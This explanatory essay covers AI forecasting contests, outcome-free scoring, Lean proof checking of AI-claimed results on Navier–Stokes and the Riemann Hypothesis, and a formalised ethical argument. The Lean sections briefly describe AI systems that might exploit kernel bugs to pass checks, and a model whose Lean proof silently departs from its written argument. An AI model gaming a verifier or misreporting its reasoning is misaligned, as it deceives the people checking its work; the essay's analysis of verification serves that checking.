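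Other measures favour the Pros somewhat more. In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot that season, and four did so in the summer. Combining more bots didn't help, because the weaker ones lowered the team's score. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

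### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best results in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from market questions, which the institute takes from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures, such as those on share prices or armed conflict.

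In 2024 superforecasters clearly beat the best language model on a set of 200 questions. They were still ahead in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models that search for recent information and make forecasts, then uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The p-value for its difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, and the values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference,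 which can mean that the two sides are equal or that there is too little evidence to separate them. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The evidence about the superforecasters is fairly limited. They last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and their score is based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for each question's estimated difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how far the market price was from the outcome. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

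Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) makes the same objection and adds others. The superforecasters had many questions and little time. The dataset questions were also new to them, while AI developers now know where those questions come from and can prepare for them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who points out that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but none of these objections depends on trusting the company.

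Good Judgment's positive evidence for superforecasters is weaker. Its *Not So Fast* describes the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when financial markets swung towards pricing in no further rises in interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. But a company that picks its examples after the event can leave out the times when barely moving was a mistake. Lerch and colleagues describe the same problem with judging forecasters by disasters.

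### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone. Metaculus runs it three times a year, for four months each time, with a $5,000 prize fund and about four new questions a week, or roughly 50 to 70 a season. Entrants can update their forecasts, and accurate forecasts earn more the longer they stand.

In the spring 2026 Cup, the best bot came third. An AI won for the first time on 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and other bots came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was under 150 hours. CNA reports that the winner is called laertes and that Mantic's bot beat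 every other entrant.

With so few questions and so many entrants, the winner probably had some luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for three bots in the top five than for one, although bots built on similar language models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. The human entrants were also not necessarily the best available. In Metaculus's separate contest that summer, Pros took the top four individual places. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, calls recent AI successes of this kind "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

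Mantic's chief executive told CNA that his bot had an advantage because it avoided a herd mentality. On a question about two Shakira songs, human forecasters leaned heavily towards the wrong answer, and the bot did not. Human forecasters use AI, and one who works at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats its system as another professional forecaster. As with hurricanes, human scores can therefore partly reflect help from AI.

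### Questions that outcomes can't score

The Cup tests forecasts over a few months, but many decisions depend on what will happen over decades. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a bot from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After about five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%. This forecast can't be checked until 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the United States has no routine system for counting colds, a problem mentioned in the bot's explanation. By then the bot will also be long out of date, so its score would be weak evidence about whichever system people were using.

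When events are rare, it takes many questions to tell apart even forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of two. Suppose that a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%. The difference could matter a great deal to an insurer or a government. But with q and d both at 0.01, the formula for sample size gives about 1,600 independent questions, on which the disaster would happen about 16 times. If the chance is one in a thousand and the second forecaster says two in a thousand, the number is about 16,000.

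Forecasting records are harder to judge when the events are related. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, at only 5% for that year. Some experts see a flaw in the forecasters' methods. Others argue that because AI capabilities tend to rise together, the misses count as one large mistake, which a good forecaster can make. It is hard to tell from the record so far which view is right.

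A conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, can be scored only if the condition is met. If the Democrats lose, a prediction market has to refund the bets. If they win, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show whether a Democratic victory would cause a crash, which is what people care about. Voters might turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a crash could be more likely after a Democratic victory without being caused by it.

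Alexander describes a partial solution to this problem that the Forecasting Research Institute is working on. Researchers ask AI systems to forecast a game of Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see how often each result follows. They can then check forecasts about the decision's effect against these results. However, a system that understands cause and effect in a game with fixed rules may do worse with elections and economies.

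### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and other forecasting researchers proposed in 2021, scores forecasts without using the outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and give both the same question. Each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast, m, so a forecaster who says p might receive a penalty of (p − m)². The organisers can calculate this as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about the year 2100.

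Someone who has to predict the answers of a group of careful, well-informed people has a good reason to study the subject carefully herself. If she expects them to look at the same evidence and reason well, her best guess at their median answer is her own estimate of the truth.

This fails when she knows something the others don't. Suppose the other group's median for some disaster is 10%, and she has good evidence that the true figure is 2%. She would receive a penalty of 0.0064 for reporting 2% and none for reporting 10%. If she expects the others to miss her evidence, she scores best by leaving it out of her forecast.

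Reciprocal scoring therefore gives up independence, because the ground truth is now the judgement of other forecasters. Like expert labels, it can't show that an AI system is better than the experts. Replacing the experts with a group of AI systems doesn't remove the problem if the systems learned from similar data and share the same mistakes. (Checks on whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other need no outcome either, but a consistent set of probabilities can still be wrong.)

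Researchers can test reciprocal scoring on questions that will soon have answers by checking whether the forecasters who do well on it also get good Brier scores. A close match would be some reason to trust the method on similar questions. It would be weaker evidence about distant and unprecedented events, where people most need a substitute for known outcomes, because experts are most likely to all be wrong in the same direction about those events.

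## Proof checking in mathematics

Mathematicians show that a claim is true by proving it, and other people can check the proof without waiting for an event. For most of history those people were specialists in the same field, so disputes about difficult proofs were between experts. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of the proofs that people or AI systems write in it. AI companies now use one of these programs, Lean, to support claims to have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

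### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user writes the statement first and then the proof. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, a and b. The second is an assumption, labelled ha, that a is even, meaning there is a number m for which a = 2m (the symbol ∃ means "there is"). The third is the same assumption about b. The fourth is the claim that a + b = 2k for some number k.

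The word "by" marks the start of the proof. The next two lines take the numbers m and n from the assumptions and label the equations a = 2m and b = 2n. The last line gives m + n as the value of k. It then replaces a and b with 2m and 2n and uses a fact from Lean's library, Nat.mul_add, to turn 2(m + n) into 2m + 2n, which makes the two sides identical. If the last line gave m instead, the equation to prove would be 2m + 2n = 2m, and Lean would reject the proof.

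Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean works in two stages. A large program called the elaborator expands commands such as "rw" into a complete proof in a very basic language. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If the kernel rejects the proof, the statement may still be true and have another proof.

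Users can build on theorems that others have already proved. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that finished a formal proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how common prime numbers are. The theorem was old, but the smaller results used to prove it went into Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where later users can cite them in one line.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

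The program that finds a proof can be enormous, unreliable or even deceptive, because a correctly working kernel rejects every faulty proof, whoever wrote it. An AI system can therefore produce thousands of faulty proofs and one valid one, and the kernel will accept only the valid one, whether or not specialists trust the system. The kernel has to be small, because people can inspect a few thousand lines of code far more thoroughly than a few million.

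Kernels can have bugs, like any other program. For several years, Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, had a bug that affected data types with more than 256 cases. A part of the kernel that did fast calculations stored each case's number in a single byte, so two different cases could get the same number. A user could then prove that two different cases were equal, and use that contradiction to prove anything. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020), which presents a verified checker for Coq, reports that people had found about one critical bug a year on average.

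A mathematician is unlikely to run into a kernel bug by accident. An AI system trained to produce anything the kernel accepts is more likely to find one, so kernel bugs may do more harm with such systems than they usually have.

Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others, so running a proof through all of them is a stronger check than using one. It would miss an error only if all the programmers had made the same mistake or the underlying logic were inconsistent.

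### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with computer calculations far too long to redo by hand.

Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years checking Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They found no mistake and, Xataka reports, declared themselves "99% certain" that it was correct. Even a 1% doubt adds up when later work depends on many such results. If ten theorems each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 10%.

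In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to have a machine check the whole argument. His team finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one part, a large set of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team also corrected errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the theorem.

The referees of the original proof had to follow the whole argument, but a sceptic checking Flyspeck's formal proof needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, such as what counts as a packing and how to measure its density. If those are right and the proof assistants work, the theorem is true.

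### When the formal statement is not the intended one

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. On Lean Zulip, a chat forum for Lean users, Violeta Hernández (2025) distinguished a proof that tricks the software into accepting a contradiction from a theorem whose statement "isn't even the correct one". Checking a proof with independent kernels helps with the first problem but not the second.

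Misstatements are easy to make. For natural numbers, Lean defines 7 − 10 as 0, because there are no negative numbers to use instead. In ordinary arithmetic n − 10 = 0 only when n is 10, but in Lean this also holds when n is 7. A user can also cheat deliberately. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the numbers or their basic operations, then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is unrelated to it. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous problems. For anything else, an expert in Lean has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. (The kernel has no opinion on premises either, which matters for the moral arguments that some philosophers have put into proof assistants.)

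A proof about sums of powers shows how a statement can be correct as written and still not be the hard problem. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems, which a public website now numbers. Problem 124 starts with a few whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. List all the powers of each base. For bases 3, 4 and 7 the lists are:

1, 3, 9, 27, …
1, 4, 16, 64, …
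1, 7, 49, 343, …

Using each entry at most once, can you make every large enough number by adding entries? Erdős asked this for bases d₁, …, dᵣ that satisfy:

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

Bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of this within hours, and the kernel accepted the proof. The problem had been open for nearly 30 years, but the argument turned out to be short:

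1. Put all the entries in order of size and let x be any one of them. For a base d, the entries smaller than x are 1, d, d² and so on, up to some power dʲ⁻¹. They add up to (dʲ − 1)/(d − 1).
2. The next power, dʲ, is at least x, so this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)], which is at least x − 1. So the entries before x always add up to at least x − 1.
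4. Suppose that the entries so far can make every number up to their total, S. The next entry, x, is at most S + 1, so adding it to the numbers already made fills in everything up to S + x. No gap ever appears, and the entries can make every number.

Step 4 is a known result called Brown's criterion. The argument depends on the 1 at the start of each list. In 1996 Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a harder problem, in which the lists leave out the 1s and possibly more of the small powers, and the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, bases 3, 4 and 7 can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, so a proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop. Erdős left this condition out of a restatement published in 1997, after his death, and the Lean version followed the restatement.

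Aristotle's proof was correct, and the Lean kernel correctly accepted it. Nobody had noticed that the theorem was easy to prove. But it didn't settle the harder problem, which was still open at the time, and only someone who compared the Lean statement with the 1996 paper could have known that.

Two sides that agree to let Lean decide a dispute still need a sound formal statement of the problem. In January 2026, users on Lean Zulip (2026) discussed a bet, to be decided by Lean, about an earlier claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They soon had to ask what state the existing formal statements of the problem were in.

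### From olympiad problems to research

The first widely noticed result checked this way came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem.

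In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while three former medallists chosen by OpenAI marked OpenAI's. This is expert judgement, but a fairly reliable kind, because the proofs are a few pages long, the problems have known solutions and graders have long experience of marking such proofs. OpenAI also published its proofs, so anyone who doubted its choice of graders could check them.

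Benchmarks with answer keys need no human grader. FrontierMath, a set of hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, stores a final answer to each problem, such as a large number, and a program compares the AI system's answer with it. But mathematicians have to get the stored answer right. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of these errors may have been badly stated questions rather than wrong answers. Where the stored answer was wrong, a system that solved the problem would have been marked wrong, just as it would against a mistaken expert label. A formal proof can be checked without an answer key, so this method also works for questions that nobody has answered before.

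Most research is too long or too specialised for olympiad-style grading. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. By August the company no longer relied on review alone. For each result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to prepare a manuscript, and the model then wrote a version of the argument in Lean.

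### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the argument about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours for the same formalisation. That figure is speculative, but the eleven years that Flyspeck took give a sense of the scale.

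The Clay Institute's official wording of the Navier-Stokes problem has four versions, A to D, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. A and B say that a flow with no outside force stays smooth. C and D say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. The claim fits the official wording, but it leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force, which many people would take to be the real question. Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were debating whether the proof answers the original problem. In it, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that the proof passed when members of the Lean community tested it with checkers they had built themselves.

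OpenAI also published a 166-page paper. Mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they believed the proof but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, said it needed "some serious re-writing" before it could help the field.

It then turned out that the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared them and found several mismatches. One concerns an operator N, which combines certain derivatives of a function, and its inverse N⁻¹. To control the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m, the two versions need to know different amounts about F:

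Paper: derivatives of F up to order m + 4
Lean: derivatives of F up to order m + 5

The kernel never checked the paper's claim, which is stronger because it needs less information. Elsewhere, the Lean code derives a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues use a much simpler example to show why this can happen. They gave an AI model a faulty proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. The kernel accepted the Lean proof, although the written proof was still wrong.

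So a Lean check can establish the theorem without showing whether the paper's proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*) that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two separate proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code matters mainly to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results, because the only support for those steps is what the AI system wrote.

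Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can reliably resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. Their theorem doesn't rule out carefully matching a particular paper to its code. *Unit* (2026) describes a new proof checker that helps with this by reporting which lemmas and definitions each formal step uses. The reader then has to compare them with a detailed written proof.

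### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, again from an unreleased model. They included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain mistakes.

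OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

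Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is about 2%, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because nobody can check hundreds of research papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about results that have not been checked in Lean. Other mathematicians have struggled to understand the texts well enough to look for errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems.

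Even the results with Lean proofs needed more work. In November Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about any such proof:

- Does the formal statement match the intended one?
- Does the code compile, that is, run through Lean without errors?
- Does it prove the statement it claims to prove?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Tools exist for the last two, but Buzzard observed that nobody had yet run them on many of the October results (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

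The release is also poor evidence of how often the model succeeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well. A kernel can verify each proof, but comparing the model's success rate with that of mathematicians requires knowing which problems the model failed to solve and how OpenAI chose the problems.

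### A result that specialists did not expect

Most of these results confirmed what specialists already believed, or answered questions they had no firm view on. But on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is commonly believed to be true.

The hypothesis concerns problems in which a computer has to make n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is impractical when n is in the hundreds. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. The hypothesis says that this fraction can't be reduced below some fixed δ greater than zero, so every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases. To disprove it, one has to show that the fraction can be made as small as desired, with one method taking about 2^(n/100) steps, another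 2^(n/1000), and so on.

Hindustan Times reports that people had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and that a disproof would reopen questions about how fast computers can do tasks in fields from biology to database management. Many published results show that a problem has no fast solution if the hypothesis holds. After a disproof, those results would leave open whether the problem is hard.

The specialists had some reason for their expectation, because decades of searching had not produced such a method. But a failed search is weak evidence about methods nobody has thought of, and a correct proof would outweigh it completely. OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study, but the newspaper's report mentions no Lean check of this result, so the result is still a claim. If the proof passes a check, the experts who expected the opposite will have been wrong, however many there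 were.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

By December, AI companies or their employees had made claims about three of the Millennium Prize Problems, one of them in two versions.

| Claim | Formal proof | Written proof | What people outside the team had confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | In Lean | 166 pages, with a partly different argument | Independent checkers accept the Lean proof |
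| Yang–Mills theory exists, one half of the problem (OpenAI, October) | About 1 million lines of Lean | 1,147 pages, unpublished when the committee reported | Five physicists convened by OpenAI judged that the Lean code matches the problem |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November) | About 17 million lines of Lean | None | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both statement and proof |
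| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November) | Depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not released in late November | 79 pages | Nothing reported |

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations behind much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that OpenAI's proof leaves out the second half of the problem, the "mass gap", which is about the masses of the particles the theory predicts. The physicists on the committee wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof, but they could still do their job, which was to check the statement.

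The Riemann Hypothesis has had the most thorough check. It concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Somebody else had written a one-line statement of this in Mathlib before Alpöge released his proof on 20 November. Both he and any sceptic could therefore accept that statement as the test before they knew the result, which isn't possible when the same person writes the proof and the formal statement.

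Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had answered Buzzard's other questions. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file, and that an isolated copy built at MIT matched it byte for byte. Separate tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement. The communities then exported the proof to a form that could not run malicious code and checked it with several kernels. All of them accepted it, one in 28 minutes. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which nearly all mathematicians accept.

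Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That guarantee depends on the system that checked those formal proofs, but a mistake would have to get past several separately written programs. Sutherland, who did the build at MIT, put the chance of anything odd at "approximately zero".

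The certificate covers the original Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which the communities' statement doesn't include. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

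Nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge chose the approach, but he admits he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Mathematicians usually want a proof partly for its ideas, which they can use on other problems. The Lean check shows only that the hypothesis is true, and people may need years to extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code.

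On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the more general version without AI. Masullo wrote it for people to read, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Within hours, readers who had used AI models wrote to Vakil about problems in the draft, and he added a note saying so. Torres doesn't report whether the problems are real. The draft has no Lean version, so specialists will have to read the disputed steps to find out.

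## What rules and proofs can settle in ethics

Chess players agree on the rules that define winning, and mathematicians mostly agree on the axioms they start from. In ethics, professions and governments write rules about what people may not do, and philosophers sometimes state a moral argument precisely enough for a proof assistant to check.

### Codes and laws

Suppose that a medical code forbids doctors to tell an employer about a patient's illness without the patient's consent. A doctor learns that a bus driver has been hiding his epilepsy, and she tells the bus company. A disciplinary panel can settle whether she broke the code by comparing what she did with what the code forbids. (Like Hart's scorer, the panel can also get it wrong.)

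The panel's verdict has most of the six features. The panel members aren't party to the dispute, and the doctor accepted the code when she joined the profession. If the wording is clear, the code gives one answer, although a phrase like "reasonable grounds" would leave more to judgement. Panels hear many cases, and an appeal can correct a bad ruling. But the verdict settles only whether the doctor broke the code. She can accept it and still maintain that she did the right thing, because the driver could have killed his passengers.

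A doctor who rejects the confidentiality rule is still doing ethics, whereas a chess player who refuses to count checkmate as a loss has stopped playing chess. Whether the confidentiality rule is right is itself a moral question, so the doctor's critics can't answer it by citing the rule.

A court can settle whether someone broke a law without settling whether they acted rightly. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, made it a crime to help someone escape from slavery. An abolitionist could accept a court's finding that a defendant had given such help and still believe the defendant had acted well.

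### Moralities as conventions or agreements

Some philosophers think morality is a convention. Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to the moral code of some society. On a simple version of this view, moral questions have rule-defined answers, and an anthropologist could find those answers by studying the code.

This gives an answer, but often not to the question in dispute. If a society's code condemns blasphemy, a member who calls the code unjust is mistaken by definition, even if she knows exactly what it requires. Two people from societies with different codes can each be right by their own code, which doesn't settle what to do when they have to live under one law. Somebody also has to decide which society counts, because the doctor belongs to a profession, a country and perhaps a church, and their codes may conflict. A relativist can accept all this, but opponents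 of relativism won't have agreed to the test, and no society's code can prove that relativism is true.

Contractualists explain morality through agreement. Real agreements settle some disputes, such as how much rent each flatmate owes. But most moral questions also affect people who never agreed to anything, including children, foreigners and future generations. Many contractualists therefore ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, and theorists disagree about the answer.

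The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Harsanyi assumed that each person had an equal chance of every position, and concluded that they would choose the highest average welfare. Rawls didn't let them use probabilities, and concluded that they would protect the worst off. Suppose that in one society of ten people, nine have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 1, while in another all ten have 6. Harsanyi's principle favours the first society because its average is 9.1 instead of 6, and Rawls's favours the second because its worst-off member has 6 instead of 1. Nobody can put people in the imagined situation to find out who was right, and choosing its conditions already involves a judgement about what is fair.

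### Gewirth's argument for a basic moral principle

It would be better to start from premises that nobody could reject. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed to have such an argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out from the point of view of someone who acts, roughly as follows:

1. I act for purposes, so I regard them as good, at least in the sense that they are worth pursuing. (A burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.)
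2. I need freedom and well-being to succeed at any purpose, so I have to regard them as necessary goods.
3. Other people therefore ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them.
4. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent, someone who acts for purposes. So I have to accept that every agent has it.

Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own. His argument is meant to show that every rational agent must accept these rights, not that the rights exist.

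Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, describe how they put the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a version of one of the proof assistants used for the Kepler conjecture. In Isabelle, a word like "good" or "interferes" starts out as an empty symbol, and only the axioms give it a role. The complete code, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2026), therefore lists every assumption that the argument needs. In ordinary words, the main ones are:

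| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| If someone acts for a purpose, that purpose is good for her | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for her, so is whatever she needs to achieve it | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Anyone who is an agent is an agent from everybody's point of view | Added |
| If something is possible, then it ought to be so, given that it is necessarily good for someone | Added |
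| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, but close to Gewirth's own wording |
| Somebody interferes with something exactly when it is not possible | Added |

"Necessarily good" here means good almost by definition, which keeps the fifth premise from turning every wish into an obligation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also assume that everyone could have freedom and well-being and could lack them, because in their logic nothing impossible or unavoidable can be obligatory.

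The first step of the proof is that freedom and well-being are necessarily good for an agent, since she needs them for any purpose. It follows that she ought to have them, and so that it ought to be possible for her to have them. By the last premise in the table, nobody ought to interfere with them, which is how Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right. The conclusion of their first version, from October 2018, was that each agent can truly say "I have this right". In April 2019 they added a stronger proof, whose conclusion is that, from each agent's standpoint, every agent has it. Isabelle can check the whole argument on an ordinary laptop in under a second.

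A program called Nitpick also tested whether the axioms contradict each other, since contradictory axioms would imply any conclusion. It found a tiny imaginary case in which all the axioms are true. The case has one individual and two possible situations, one in which she has freedom and well-being and another in which she doesn't. So the axioms are consistent, though they may still be false of real people.

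### What critics can still reject

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the problems they fixed in Gewirth's argument minor and say they aren't defending his theory. But two of the premises they had to add are far from obvious.

One is the premise about interference. It implies that if an earthquake makes it impossible for someone to survive, somebody is interfering with her well-being, although nobody has done anything to her. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also tried a weaker form of the premise, which had to hold only from each agent's actual situation. With that version, their programs could neither prove the conclusion nor find a counterexample.

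The other is the step from "good for someone" to "ought to be so". It is the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work. But their symbol for "ought" doesn't specify who has the obligation, so an obligation that begins with one agent's needs can end up applying to everyone else. The premise also covers every agent from the start, so the proof can move from "I" to "everyone" by logic alone, as Gewirth wanted. Someone who doubts that other people's needs place her under any obligation can accept the logic and still reject the premise.

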